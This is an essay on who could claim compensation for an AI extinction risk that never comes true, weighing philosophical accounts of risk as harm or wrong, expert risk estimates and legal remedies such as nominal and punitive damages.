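# Who can claim compensation for an AI extinction risk that never materializes

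## The question and the people it concerns

Developers of advanced AI may be exposing everyone alive to some chance of human extinction. Lawyers and moral philosophers have worked out in detail what people owe to those they injure, but what people owe to those they only endanger is less developed and more disputed. Extinction risk is hard to fit into either account. Nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation after an extinction, and if it never happens, nobody has died from it and developers can argue that there is no harm to compensate.

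Suppose a company releases an AI system that has a 1 in 100 chance of killing every human being. The danger ends after a few years, when researchers find a way to make such systems safe, and nobody dies. Later it becomes clear beyond dispute that the odds really were 1 in 100. With about eight billion people alive, the expected death toll was 80 million, although in any actual outcome either everyone would die or no one would. Who can claim compensation from the company?

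The question concerns two groups. The exposed are all the people alive at any time during the risk, whether or not they knew about it. Later people are those conceived after the risk had passed. Considering each group under both catastrophe and survival gives four cases.

| | Catastrophe | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| **The exposed** | They die, and so does anyone who could have paid them. | They are unhurt. For some years they ran a 1 in 100 risk of death. |
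| **Later people** | They never exist. | They exist, and were never in danger of dying from it. |

The left-hand column is what made the gamble serious, but only the right-hand column contains anyone who could ask for money.

### Harm, wrong and claim

A smaller accident illustrates the terms. A man fells a tree in his garden and it crashes through his neighbour's greenhouse. Her loss is measured against a baseline, which here is the situation in which the greenhouse still stands. A harm is a setback that leaves someone worse off than the baseline, so she has been harmed. A wrong is a breach of something owed to a particular person. Because she lives next door, the man owed it to her to check where the tree would land, and if he was careless he has also wronged her. She then has a claim, which is an entitlement to have him, rather than anyone else, put things right. Compensation is what he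 pays to bring her back up to the baseline, in this case enough to replace the glass and perhaps the tomatoes.

Harm and wrong don't always occur together. If a freak storm blows a man's sound tree onto his neighbor's greenhouse, she is harmed but he hasn't wronged her. If he climbs over the fence while she is out, saws the tree from her side and leaves her garden as he found it, he has wronged her but she has lost nothing. Whether she is harmed also depends on what her situation is compared with. If she had already hired builders to demolish the greenhouse the next morning, losing it to the tree would leave her worse off than she was the day before, but hardly worse off than she was about to be.

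Suppose a man fells a tree without looking, and it lands a metre from a woman asleep in a deckchair. He has imposed a pure risk on her, meaning a risk of harm that never results in that harm. Most people would say that he owes her an apology. Whether he owes her money is much less clear, since her property, health and finances are the same as if he had stayed indoors. The survivors of an extinction risk that never materializes are in her position, though there are eight billion of them. Like her, many were unaware of the risk.

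A year later the woman conceives a daughter, who was never in the garden. If the trunk had landed on her mother, the daughter would never have existed. It is hard to say who would have suffered in that case, even though her escape looks very narrow, because there would have been no daughter for whom things had gone badly. Her non-existence would have been a victimless outcome, meaning one that may seem bad although it is worse for nobody. Later people are in the same position as the daughter.

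Another obstacle for future people is what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A choice cannot make people worse off if they would never have existed without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces this to how easily any given person might never have been conceived. With a split-second delay, a different sperm cell would probably have fertilized the egg and somebody else would have been born. Serious action on climate change would alter when children are conceived worldwide, so it would probably lead to different, better-off people being born instead of improving the lives of those who would otherwise have existed. Given the intuition that, in Derek Parfit's words, "what is bad must be bad for someone", it is difficult to name a person whom the reckless policy wronged. An AI industry big enough to threaten everyone would also change who meets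 whom, and when, so someone born in 2060 probably owes their existence to both the risky course history took and its lucky outcome.

The same obstacle affects some people who were exposed to the risk. A child conceived two years into a dangerous project may exist only because the project began, so she cannot easily complain that it did. But she can complain about what the developer did after her conception, because if it had stopped then, she would still have existed and been spared the danger.

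### The Risk Compensation Principle

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) gave an early answer to the question of what people exposed to AI risk are owed. They consider machine superintelligence, AI that far outstrips human cognitive abilities. They ask how the special circumstances of such a technology should change policy, whatever values the policymaker starts with, and they defend no particular moral theory. One of those circumstances is what they call a risk externality, a danger that falls on people who neither take part in the activity nor consent to it. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but still bears her share of the risk. They conclude that fairness requires that she also receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well.

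They generalize this to a Risk Compensation Principle that would also apply outside AI. Under it, policymakers should "consider arranging for those exposed to risk from another's activities to be compensated". The payment covers the chance of injury, which the paper calls "probabilistic harm". The case for the principle is especially strong where full compensation after the injury is impossible or will not arrive. The paper's examples are a dead victim and a culprit without enough money or insurance. Extinction is the extreme case of both, since it would kill victims and culprits alike.

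Such compensation might be called a direct payment, because it is owed for bearing the risk, whether or not the harm occurs. The more familiar arrangement is a guarantee, under which the man with the saw promises to pay in full if he hits something and nothing otherwise. A guarantee that pays only in the event of extinction is useless to the girl in Azerbaijan, who would be dead, but she could at least collect a share of the gains if the world came through safely.

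The principle is a weaker basis for billing anyone, though, than it first looks. Under it, policymakers who already give fairness some weight should consider an arrangement. That falls short of a claim, which would belong to the girl herself and hold against the developer whatever policymakers thought. The phrase "probabilistic harm" also assumes that exposure to a danger is a kind of harm. The paper offers no argument for this, and someone who thinks the woman in the deckchair lost nothing will want one.

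Bostrom and colleagues caution that activities which create risks for strangers often benefit strangers too, and that a rule charging innovators for the risks without crediting them for the benefits could produce worse incentives than no rule at all. The benefits of superintelligence might be enormous. The paper mentions better medicine, far higher incomes and even the possibility that people now alive escape death from ageing. A developer could reasonably say that better medicine has already compensated the girl. She would have to reply that a slower and safer project would have given her the same medicine, so the dispute would again be about which baseline to use.

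The paper also gives two reasons for sharing the gains of AI that are easy to confuse with compensation. First, nobody yet knows who will end up rich from superintelligence, so nearly everyone has reason to favour an insurance-like scheme that spreads the gains. Second, in a vastly richer economy a tiny fraction of output could give every person a good life, so even slight generosity would be enough. Both reasons could extend to people born long afterwards. Because neither reason depends on anyone having been in danger, a payment made on these grounds is not compensation for risk.

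Compensation proper is owed to a group that includes, in the paper's words, "at least, all humans who are alive" when the dangerous transition takes place. The phrase "at least" leaves open whether later people are also included. The paper's list of policy goals again includes everybody alive at the transition, and adds in brackets "or who could be negatively affected by it". Whether later people could be negatively affected is disputed, since the bad outcome for them was never to exist. The wording allows readers who think that later people had a stake in being born to count them, but it also allows readers who think that non-existence is bad for nobody to apply the bracket only to others, such as people born in the aftermath of a lesser disaster.

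### Current estimates of the danger

A 1% risk is modest by present standards. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, that asked AI experts for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Assuming slow progress, with AI no more than a capable assistant, the median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert put it at 1%, 5% and 10%.

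The best-known estimates for extinction itself come from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. It also reports a mean of 50.5% for a similar question put to the audience of an event at Harvard. That audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so its answer is a poor guide to informed opinion at large. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Kauk asked 241 language models the same question and found a median of 10% with far less spread. Language models learn from what people write, so their agreement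 is weak evidence about the actual risk.

All these surveys measure something broader than extinction. Permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses control of its own future, would leave living people who have lost a great deal and could in principle have claims, and so would a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population. Only extinction removes every claimant. A respondent's probability for extinction alone can be no higher than the one they gave for the wider category, but how much lower it is can't be determined from these figures.

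Some people inside the companies have been blunter. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," Coxon wrote in the same post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), publicly agreed. Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger personally puts the risk at more than 10% within the next decade and admits that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite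 safety risk*. According to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, estimated about 50%, with no timeframe, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly estimated 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

On-the-record statements are more guarded and give no odds. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "a real risk" that AI development will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. That September, Anthropic's chief executive listed loss of control among the serious risks and argued that developers must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote in a personal essay that "a genuine loss of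 control event" is entirely possible if people fail to act (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one. Geoffrey Hinton estimates the risk at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that any such number is a gut feeling. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's summary, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the survey suggests they are not. However, an open question about researchers' main worry is a poor measure of how likely they think extinction is, because a researcher can put the probability at 5% and still worry more about something nearer at hand.

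For calculating compensation, the numbers are weak evidence of how large the risk is, and none of them divides it among developers. The insiders' statements are better evidence of what people at these companies believed while the work went on. A developer whose own head of alignment science puts the chance of extinction above 10% will struggle to argue later that nobody saw the danger. Another question is whether anyone is responsible for the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If that is right, responsibility for the risk can be assigned, though perhaps to more than one party.

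## Whether exposure to a danger that passes is a harm

Many people believe that a wrongdoer owes compensation only to those he has harmed, as Rowe notes in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* If they are right, people who survive exposure to a risk must show that they lost something. Such a loss is easier to look for in a case with only two people. In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) describes a housemate who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping woman, pointing a gun at her and pulling the trigger once. No bullet fires, and the housemate never does it again. Suppose that the chance of a shot was one in six, as in a similar case in Maheshwari's *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* (2024), and that the woman wakes unhurt and never finds out.

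In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), the legal philosopher Stephen Perry distinguishes two tests for whether someone is worse off. The historical test compares her with how she was before the other person acted. The counterfactual test compares her with how she would have been if the other person had done nothing. Neither the sleeper nor the woman in the deckchair seems worse off by either test. Anyone who says the housemate harmed the sleeper needs to find a loss she could suffer without noticing it and without it changing anything else in her life.

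### Losses that some survivors really suffer

If the housemate confesses at breakfast, the sleeper may be distressed, fear another visit, buy a lock, spend nights with friends or move out. Bowen accepts that any of these might harm her, but they come from learning about the game, and she might never have learned. Maheshwari argues in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (2021) that risk harms people only indirectly, through consequences such as psychological distress, and only in a narrow range of cases. On that view, a sleeper who never finds out has not been harmed.

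Many people exposed to an AI extinction risk would suffer losses because they knew about it. One man might lie awake for months and pay a therapist, another might spend his savings on a shelter, and a student might drop out of medical school because she doesn't expect humanity to survive long enough for her to practice. These losses are real even if the danger turns out to have been small, but that doesn't settle whether a court would award compensation for them.

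The student's loss is harder to classify than the cost of the shelter. Perry discusses an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which somebody detains a beauty contestant and so keeps her from winning a million dollars. Feinberg concludes that she is no worse off than before, but worse off than she would have been. The student never had a medical career, so her loss too may count as a harm only under the counterfactual test, while the cost of the shelter counts under both. Perry prefers the historical test for deciding whether there was a harm, though he thinks the counterfactual test should often decide how much compensation is due.

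Fear is also a poor measure of danger, because it depends on what people hear. A company that published its own estimate of the risk would probably frighten more people than one that kept quiet about an equally dangerous system. If distress were the only harm, the company that published would have harmed more people. Paying for therapy and shelters would also not compensate people who were never afraid. They were exposed to the same risk as everyone else, but it is much harder to say how the exposure alone harmed them.

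### What the sleeper might have lost

In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), Finkelstein argues that the sleeper lost some welfare as soon as the housemate put her at risk. As Rowe explains the argument, people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and whoever imposes one lowers the victim's "baseline welfare". Other things being equal, people want a chance of a benefit and don't want a chance of a harm, and they are better off when these preferences are satisfied and worse off when they are thwarted. A student essay in Lex Loci (2013) defends Finkelstein's theory that exposure to risk is a form of harm, on a par with physical injury.

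A lottery ticket is worth something before the draw even if it loses. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, similarly describe a person exposed to a risk as "prospectively worse off". But a losing ticket is worth nothing after the draw, and the sleeper's prospects recovered as soon as the gun clicked, so Finkelstein has to say that a drop in someone's prospects is still a loss after those prospects have fully recovered.

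Bowen objects that most people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid what it might lead to. Suppose a man wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes skiing. The snow did him no good, because he wanted it only for skiing. Similarly, the sleeper wants not to be in danger because she wants not to be shot. Nobody shot her, so it is hard to see how thwarting her wish not to be in danger made her life go worse.

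Bowen questions whether people want safety for its own sake. Imagine a woman who knows she would be compensated so well for an injury, and for any anxiety about it, that she doesn't mind whether it happens. It would seem odd for her to object to the mere chance of it. This test works less well for death, since few people would be indifferent to dying, whatever the compensation. Bowen's second argument doesn't rely on the test. If some people do want safety for its own sake, the housemate harms only them, so of two people asleep in front of the same gun, one could be harmed and the other not, depending on why they dislike danger.

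The preference account still has defenders. *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, argues that unwanted exposure is enough to harm someone if wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the same position against the objection that no such harm exists, but acknowledges that the position is widely unpopular.

John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, holds that the sleeper lost some of her autonomy. A person needs a range of acceptable options to run her own life. If somebody lays a trap on a path, she can no longer walk there safely, and on Oberdiek's view she has lost an option even if she never goes that way. Enough traps would leave her with nowhere to go. Bowen replies that the sleeper was not choosing anything when the housemate pulled the trigger, and that all the later choices the gun might have ended were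 still open to her in the morning. Oberdiek's view also has difficulty with babies and people in the late stages of Alzheimer's disease, because they have little or no autonomy to lose, yet playing roulette with them is surely no better than playing it with the sleeper.

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, adds the case of someone who fires at a person in a coma, who had no plans to walk anywhere. Placani also doubts that the survivor of an attempted murder would complain mainly about losing the option of stepping to the left, when what matters is that somebody tried to kill her. Placani therefore argues that the loss is one of dignity, which she treats as an interest in having others respect one's equal moral worth. In one of her examples, a woman aims at her mother from a distance, and a passing car blocks the shot. Placani holds that the mother is still worse off, because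 her daughter has made her a target.

Perry objects in general to counting exposure to risk as a harm. He thinks that only setbacks to core interests are harms, and that a person's interest in not being put at risk merely derives from a more basic interest in not being injured. Placani avoids this objection by arguing that dignity is itself a core interest, and Perry's own list includes it.

But her argument covers only risks that somebody imposes without consent and with the aim of causing harm. She sets aside people like a man who puts obstacles on a drag-race track to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. A housemate who plays roulette for fun may belong in the same group. She allows that reckless or negligent risks can also offend against dignity, but leaves open which ones do.

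Rowe has a different objection. Suppose the attacker mistakenly loads a blank, reasonably believing it is a live round. The insult to the victim is the same as with a live round, although nothing could have killed him. If such insults are harms, the harm comes from the insult, and the risk adds nothing to it.

### Which survivors could claim

When the danger is extinction, the four accounts pick out different survivors.

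| What counts as the loss | An adult who worried and spent money | An adult who never heard of AI | A newborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress and its costs (Maheshwari) | Yes | No | No |
| A thwarted preference (Finkelstein) | Yes, if she didn't want the risk | Yes, if she wouldn't have wanted it | Doubtful |
| Fewer safe options (Oberdiek) | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| An affront to dignity (Placani) | Only if recklessness counts | Only if recklessness counts | Only if recklessness counts |

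Someone can have a relevant preference without having thought about the matter. Bowen counts a desire as actual if the person would report it when asked, and most people who have never heard of AI would say they don't want it to kill them. A newborn could not answer, and some adults would answer differently. A woman with a terminal illness, for example, might have welcomed a 1 in 100 risk of extinction for the sake of a cure. On the preference account, the developer did not harm her, but it did harm her neighbour, who faced the same danger and did not want it.

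Oberdiek's trap makes one path worse than the others, but extinction risk is the same on every path. The girl in Azerbaijan could not have reduced her risk by moving house or changing schools, so it gave her no reason to choose one option over another. Oberdiek might answer that all her options became unsafe at once. That would be a complete loss of autonomy, which is hard to believe of the billions of people who went on marrying, planting crops and changing jobs.

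Seth Lazar's version of the autonomy view fits extinction risk better. He argues that people harm us if they avoidably leave us dependent on luck to escape a wrongful harm, because the more we depend on luck, the less control we have over our lives. Everyone exposed to the risk depended on luck in this way, wherever they lived. However, this argument doesn't cover newborns, who have no control over their lives to lose.

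Developers don't aim at extinction, and most of them would be as devastated by it as the man at the drag race, so Placani's argument applies to them only if it extends to recklessness. If it does, it protects everyone equally, and her example of the person in a coma suggests that victims need not be able to notice or understand what somebody is doing to them. Developers would still have a defence, because Placani excludes risks to which people consent, and she counts as consent whatever a reasonable person in similar circumstances would accept. A developer could argue that reasonable people would take a 1 in 100 risk in return for far better medicine. Rowe's example of the blank is also a problem for this argument. A company that released a harmless system in the mistaken belief that it might kill everyone would have insulted humanity as badly as one that released a dangerous system, and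 so would owe as much.

### Whether there was any danger

Perry's other argument against treating risk as harm is more radical because it questions whether the sleeper was ever in danger. "One in six" may be an epistemic probability, which measures how strongly somebody believes something or how far the evidence supports it. The housemate doesn't know where the bullet is, so one in six is a sensible estimate, but a friend who had looked into the cylinder would say zero. As Rowe puts it, a risk of this kind exists only in the mind of the person imposing it, and one person's belief cannot by itself set back another person's interests.

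For risk to be a harm, then, the probability must be objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Writers on the ethics of risk usually understand objective probabilities as frequencies. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, gives the example of a woman with a 0.1 risk of a heart attack. On this reading, 10% of the people who are relevantly similar to her (her reference class) have one.

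It is hard to decide who is relevantly similar. Among all sleepers targeted with a revolver that has one bullet in six chambers, about one in six will die when the trigger is pulled, but among those targeted when an empty chamber is in line with the barrel, none will. The sleeper belongs to both groups, and the frequencies alone don't determine which group gives her true risk. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) surveys many ways to define a single person's risk and concludes that the concept remains "subtle and elusive". Adler's *Risk, Death and Harm* (2003) argues that if liability requires harm, imposing a risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime.

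The last step assumes determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, one can keep adding facts about the gun, the housemate's grip and the spin of the cylinder until the reference class contains only cases that end the same way. As Lex Loci reports Perry's argument, someone with full information could tell from the outset which exposures would set the victim back. On this view, each victim was either certain to be harmed or in no danger. The sleeper woke up, so she had been in no danger, and "one in six" described only what the housemate didn't know. The same essay reports Finkelstein's answer that the argument is relevant only if outcomes such as injury and death are the only harms that merit compensation. But she still has to explain what the sleeper's risk consisted of if full information would have shown that there was none.

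Rowe raises a similar problem by asking when the harm would begin. In his example, a gun points at a man on a park bench, and a bingo machine with 20 balls will fire it if number 13 comes up. Before anyone switches the machine on, there is no risk. Once a ball has dropped, the outcome is settled. The harm would therefore have to begin while the balls are tumbling, but the tumbling does nothing to the man. Suppose that a perfect predictor, who knows every cause at work, can see that 13 won't come up. Someone who looked after the man's interests and knew of the prediction would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. If the risk were itself a harm, Rowe argues, it would be worth paying something to remove it.

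Stefánsson replies by defining objective probability differently, as the judgement an ideal reasoner would reach if he knew as much as it is possible to know. Facts that don't depend on what anyone believes determine that judgement, just as they determine the temperature. Hot weather can make a run unsafe whether or not the runner owns a thermometer, and a high risk of a heart attack can set back a woman's interest in safety even if she never hears of it. On this account, the harm to the man on the bench begins when somebody presses the start button. Rowe's predictor is not a counterexample, because if perfect prediction is possible, the ideal reasoner would also have put the chance at zero, so the man was never at risk.

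The reply answers Rowe, but it gives survivors less than they might hope for, because whether they were harmed now depends on how much it was possible to know. Suppose the system in the opening example was never going to kill anyone, given how its makers had built it and where they released it, but their tests were too crude to show this. If an ideal reasoner could have worked it out, the objective risk was zero and the exposed suffered no harm, however frightening the estimates were at the time. If even an ideal reasoner would have been left with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the developer set back an interest in safety that all the exposed presumably share, including newborns and people who had never heard of AI. This account would let more survivors claim than any other, but it would also be the hardest for them to apply, since they would need to know what an ideal reasoner would have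 thought.

The frequency account is even less helpful for extinction risks. When a factory leaks a carcinogen, investigators can count how many of its neighbours fall ill. People exposed to an extinction risk either die together or survive together, so counting deaths among them can't give a frequency. Finding a frequency of 1 in 100 would require comparing a hundred worlds that each released such an AI system, and we can observe only one.

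### If the danger had come true

Bowen's final argument applies on any interpretation of probability. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of an electric shock and another has a 25% chance of the same shock. Suppose also that the shock is a harm of 100 units, and that exposure to the risk adds a harm equal to the chance of the shock multiplied by those 100 units. If neither shock comes, the first person has suffered a harm of 50 and the second a harm of 25, which may sound reasonable. If both shocks come, the totals are 150 and 125, yet hardly anyone would say that the same shock left one person worse off than the other.

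An extinction would produce the same result on a larger scale. It could kill, on the same day, a man who had lived through all the dangerous years and a baby born in the final week. Dying may well be worse for one of them, for instance because the baby loses more years of life. But if exposure is a harm, the man has also suffered years of a further harm that the baby mostly escaped, and it seems odd to count that harm in addition to his death.

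Finkelstein and Placani both answer that when the danger comes true, the harm of the risk is absorbed into the final harm. Placani compares it to a seed that becomes part of the plant. Both victims then suffer a total harm of 100. Bowen points out that, on this view, the same shock makes the first person worse off by 50 and the second by 75. Such a difference can make sense, as when two buyers owe different balances on the same car because they put down different deposits, but a deposit is part of the car's price. Neither Finkelstein nor Placani gives a convincing reason to think that being in danger of a shock is part of having one, and without a reason their answer looks designed to make the totals match.

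Exposure alone is therefore a weak basis for saying that the sleeper was harmed, and the same is true for the survivors of an extinction risk unless they also suffered distress or expense. Bowen does not think this excuses the housemate. Playing roulette with a sleeping woman plainly matters morally, but he thinks the explanation must be something other than a loss to her.

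## Whether it is a wrong, and what a wrong without a loss calls for

The man who climbed over his neighbour's fence to saw down the tree wronged her without causing her any loss, because the garden was hers and he needed her permission. If the survivors of an extinction risk have a complaint like hers, they can make it without showing a loss, but they need to show that the developer owed it to each of them not to endanger them, or at least not without a good enough reason.

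### A right against risk

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends the simplest version of this idea, which he calls the Risk Thesis: everyone has a right that other people not impose risks of harm on them. The thesis explains what the housemate did wrong when he played roulette on the sleeping woman, and why a bystander could have used force to stop him. It also covers newborns and people who have never heard of AI, since nobody has to know about a right to have it.

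A right not to be put at any risk by others seems to forbid ordinary activities. Driving to the shops puts pedestrians at a small risk of death, and lighting a gas stove endangers the flat next door.

McCarthy replies that this assumes rights are absolute. Suppose a man needs a little of some drug to stay alive, and the only supply belongs to a neighbour who is away. He may take it. He could not take it for mere pleasure, or if she needed it to survive. Following the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, McCarthy concludes that people may infringe a right when the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right's holder. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 0.1 chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as the certainty of a one-unit harm. A drive in the country imposes so little risk that the driver's pleasure justifies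 it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a badly injured passenger to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is so dangerous that normally no amount of good would justify it.

On this measure, playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun is no worse than taking a Sunday drive that gives him the same one in a million chance of death, if both give the same pleasure. Most people would allow the drive but not the game. McCarthy suggests that they distinguish between intending something bad and merely foreseeing it, and that a theory of rights can account for this distinction. AI developers are more like the driver than the roulette player, because the danger is a by-product of what they are trying to do.

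AI developers could also point to great benefits. About 60 million people die every year, so a company that really could start preventing most deaths two years sooner would save more than the 80 million lives expected to be lost in the opening example. But a benefit counts only if the company could not have achieved it more safely. In McCarthy's example, Smith could dispose of a noxious chemical safely at some expense. If he dumps it instead, the only benefit that counts is the money he saves. Likewise, a developer could count the two years gained but not medicine that would have come anyway. McCarthy adds that the benefit must probably be much greater than the burden, and that perhaps no benefit could justify some burdens. He also thinks people should normally ask before infringing a right, unless asking would be unduly onerous. Asking eight billion people certainly would be, but that hardly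 excuses a company for asking nobody.

Thomson herself rejects the Risk Thesis, partly because a driver who gives a passer-by a one in ten million chance of death hardly seems to infringe anyone's rights. She also rejects limiting the right to high risks. McCarthy uses Smith's chemical to show the problem with such a limit. If Smith dumps it in a pond, his neighbour Bloggs bears a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people each bear a one in a million risk. If only the first risk counts as high, Smith infringes a right by using the pond but not by using the river, even though the river's expected death toll is 100,000 times greater.

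A right against high risks alone would still apply to the company in the opening example, because a 1 in 100 risk is high on any reasonable view. But a smaller developer might add only one in a million to everyone's risk of death. Among eight billion people that is an expected 8,000 deaths, and nobody would have a complaint under such a right.

The Risk Thesis also avoids the double counting that was a problem for the view that risk is a harm. McCarthy holds that knowingly harming someone is just imposing a risk of harm with a probability of one. On this view there is no separate right against being harmed, so someone who is put at risk and then injured can't claim once for the risk and again for the injury.

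### Doubts about the right

Thomson imagines playing Russian roulette on someone who is unhurt and never finds out. She asks whether she infringed a right of theirs and answers, "It does not seem obvious that I did" (quoted in Fried 2012, *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*). Thomson also points out that people who infringe a right usually owe compensation, yet hardly anyone pays for merely endangering somebody. McCarthy answers that a promise to pay for any injury already compensates people for the risk, but this assumes that someone will survive to collect, which extinction rules out.

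His argument also depends on judging actions by their expected consequences. He admits there is a lot to be said for judging them by their actual consequences instead. On that view, the company's release may have been permissible simply because everyone lived.

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd distinguishes wrongdoing from culpability in *The Deontology of Negligence* (1996). Roughly, wrongdoing depends on what people do to others, and culpability on what they believe and choose. If risk bears only on culpability, the housemate is highly culpable but has not wronged the sleeper. The state might still have reason to punish him, but she would have no complaint of her own.

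Fried thinks much of this debate rests on a confusion, because imposing a risk and imposing a harm are the same conduct seen at different times. Speeding past a school looks like a risk beforehand and, if the driver hits a child, like a harm afterwards. People have to decide what to do before they know how it will turn out, so a rule of conduct can't depend on the result. If releasing a dangerous AI system were wrong only when it killed everyone, no one would survive to hold anyone responsible.

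This is a good reason to condemn the company whether or not anyone dies, but it doesn't yet give the survivors a complaint. Fried also argues that critics of cost-benefit analysis have not found another workable way to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. McCarthy's rule, which weighs good against burdens, looks open to the same charge. If the release was wrong only because its expected costs exceeded its expected benefits, it is unclear why the girl in Azerbaijan in particular could complain about it.

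### Why the complaint belongs to the survivors

Oberdiek gives the example of a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. He thinks a woman the driver nearly hit could truthfully say the driver wronged her, even if she was neither hurt nor upset. In his view, anyone who exposes others to risk has to justify it, even if no one is injured, though many risks are justified.

Oberdiek traces the wrong to a loss of autonomy, but that loss is as hard to find here as it was when the question was harm. Anthony Sebok, reviewing Oberdiek in *Are Risks Wrong?* (Jotwell, 2013), can't find it either, but thinks Oberdiek's instinct is right. Anyone who shares that instinct must explain the wrong without relying on the victim having lost something.

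Rahul Kumar offers one in *Risking and Wronging* (2015). As a contractualist, he thinks that what people owe each other depends on principles nobody could reasonably reject. Such principles entitle each person to expect others to give her interests proper weight when they decide what to do. The housemate fails to do this when he pulls the trigger, so he has wronged the sleeper before either could know whether the gun will fire. The complaint is hers because he gave too little weight to her life.

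For extinction risk, the question is whether people could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the release. Suppose the principle let any company take a 1 in 100 risk of killing everyone whenever its directors thought the benefits were worth it. After 70 such releases, the chance that anyone was still alive would be slightly below 50%. People could surely reject that principle. They would find it harder to reject one that allowed a single release to stop an even greater danger, such as a pandemic that was likely to kill everyone.

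This account also handles two problems better than the view that risk is itself a harm. Rowe's attacker, who fires a blank that he reasonably believes is live, puts nobody in danger, but he seems to have wronged the man he aimed at. Survivors also would not have to establish what odds an ideal reasoner would have assigned. They could rely on what the developer knew or should have known, and might find evidence of this in its documents and its staff's public statements. The case that a reckless developer wronged the survivors is therefore much stronger than the case that it harmed them.

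### Whether a wrong calls for money

It doesn't follow that the developer owes them anything. McCarthy's drug example shows that one person can owe another money without having acted wrongly, since the man was allowed to take the drug but still has to pay the other person. Someone may also act wrongly without owing money. Oberdiek accepts that some moral wrongs create no legal liability.

Fried explains why people so often treat whether conduct is wrong and what remedy it calls for as a single question. In a negligence case, a court that finds the defendant careless also orders him to pay for the injury he caused. But lawmakers chose to link the finding to the payment and could have done otherwise. Most accident lawsuits require an injury, she argues, "because of the remedy sought, not the scope of the right". People sue for compensation, and without an injury there is nothing to compensate.

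Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, propose that courts should hear claims about unreasonable risks even when nobody gets hurt. They accept that such claims can't lead to compensatory damages, and would often prefer an injunction, a court order for the defendant to stop. An injunction is a good remedy while the danger lasts, but it comes too late for people who sue after the danger has passed.

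A company can still apologize to everybody at once, acknowledging that the survivors were entitled to better treatment. But an apology costs it little money, and if it made a fortune from the gamble and kept all of it, many people would doubt that it was sorry.

Courts can also award nominal damages, a trivial sum given in recognition that the defendant violated somebody's rights. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that they can be available for a violation of freedom of speech. But a dollar for each of eight billion people comes to $8 billion, which could ruin the company while doing little for the recipients. Adar and Perry foresee this sort of difficulty and suggest that where a risk affects very many people, courts might have to refuse individual payments and allow only an injunction or a single award of punitive damages.

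Punitive damages punish outrageous conduct, and in some places recklessness is enough. US courts compare the amount with the harm the defendant caused or might have caused, which would hardly limit an award for endangering the human race. But how much a wrongdoer deserves to pay doesn't settle who should get the money. A fine goes to the government that imposes it and punitive damages usually go to whoever sued, so the girl in Azerbaijan might receive nothing from either.

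### A share of the profits

Two other remedies could give survivors a share of AI profits. One is a fee for the permission the AI developer never asked for. In the English case of *Wrotham Park* (1974), a builder put up houses in breach of a covenant that protected a neighbouring estate. The estate lost no value, and the judge refused to have the houses pulled down. Instead, he ordered the builder to pay 5% of its expected profit as a reasonable price for release from the covenant.

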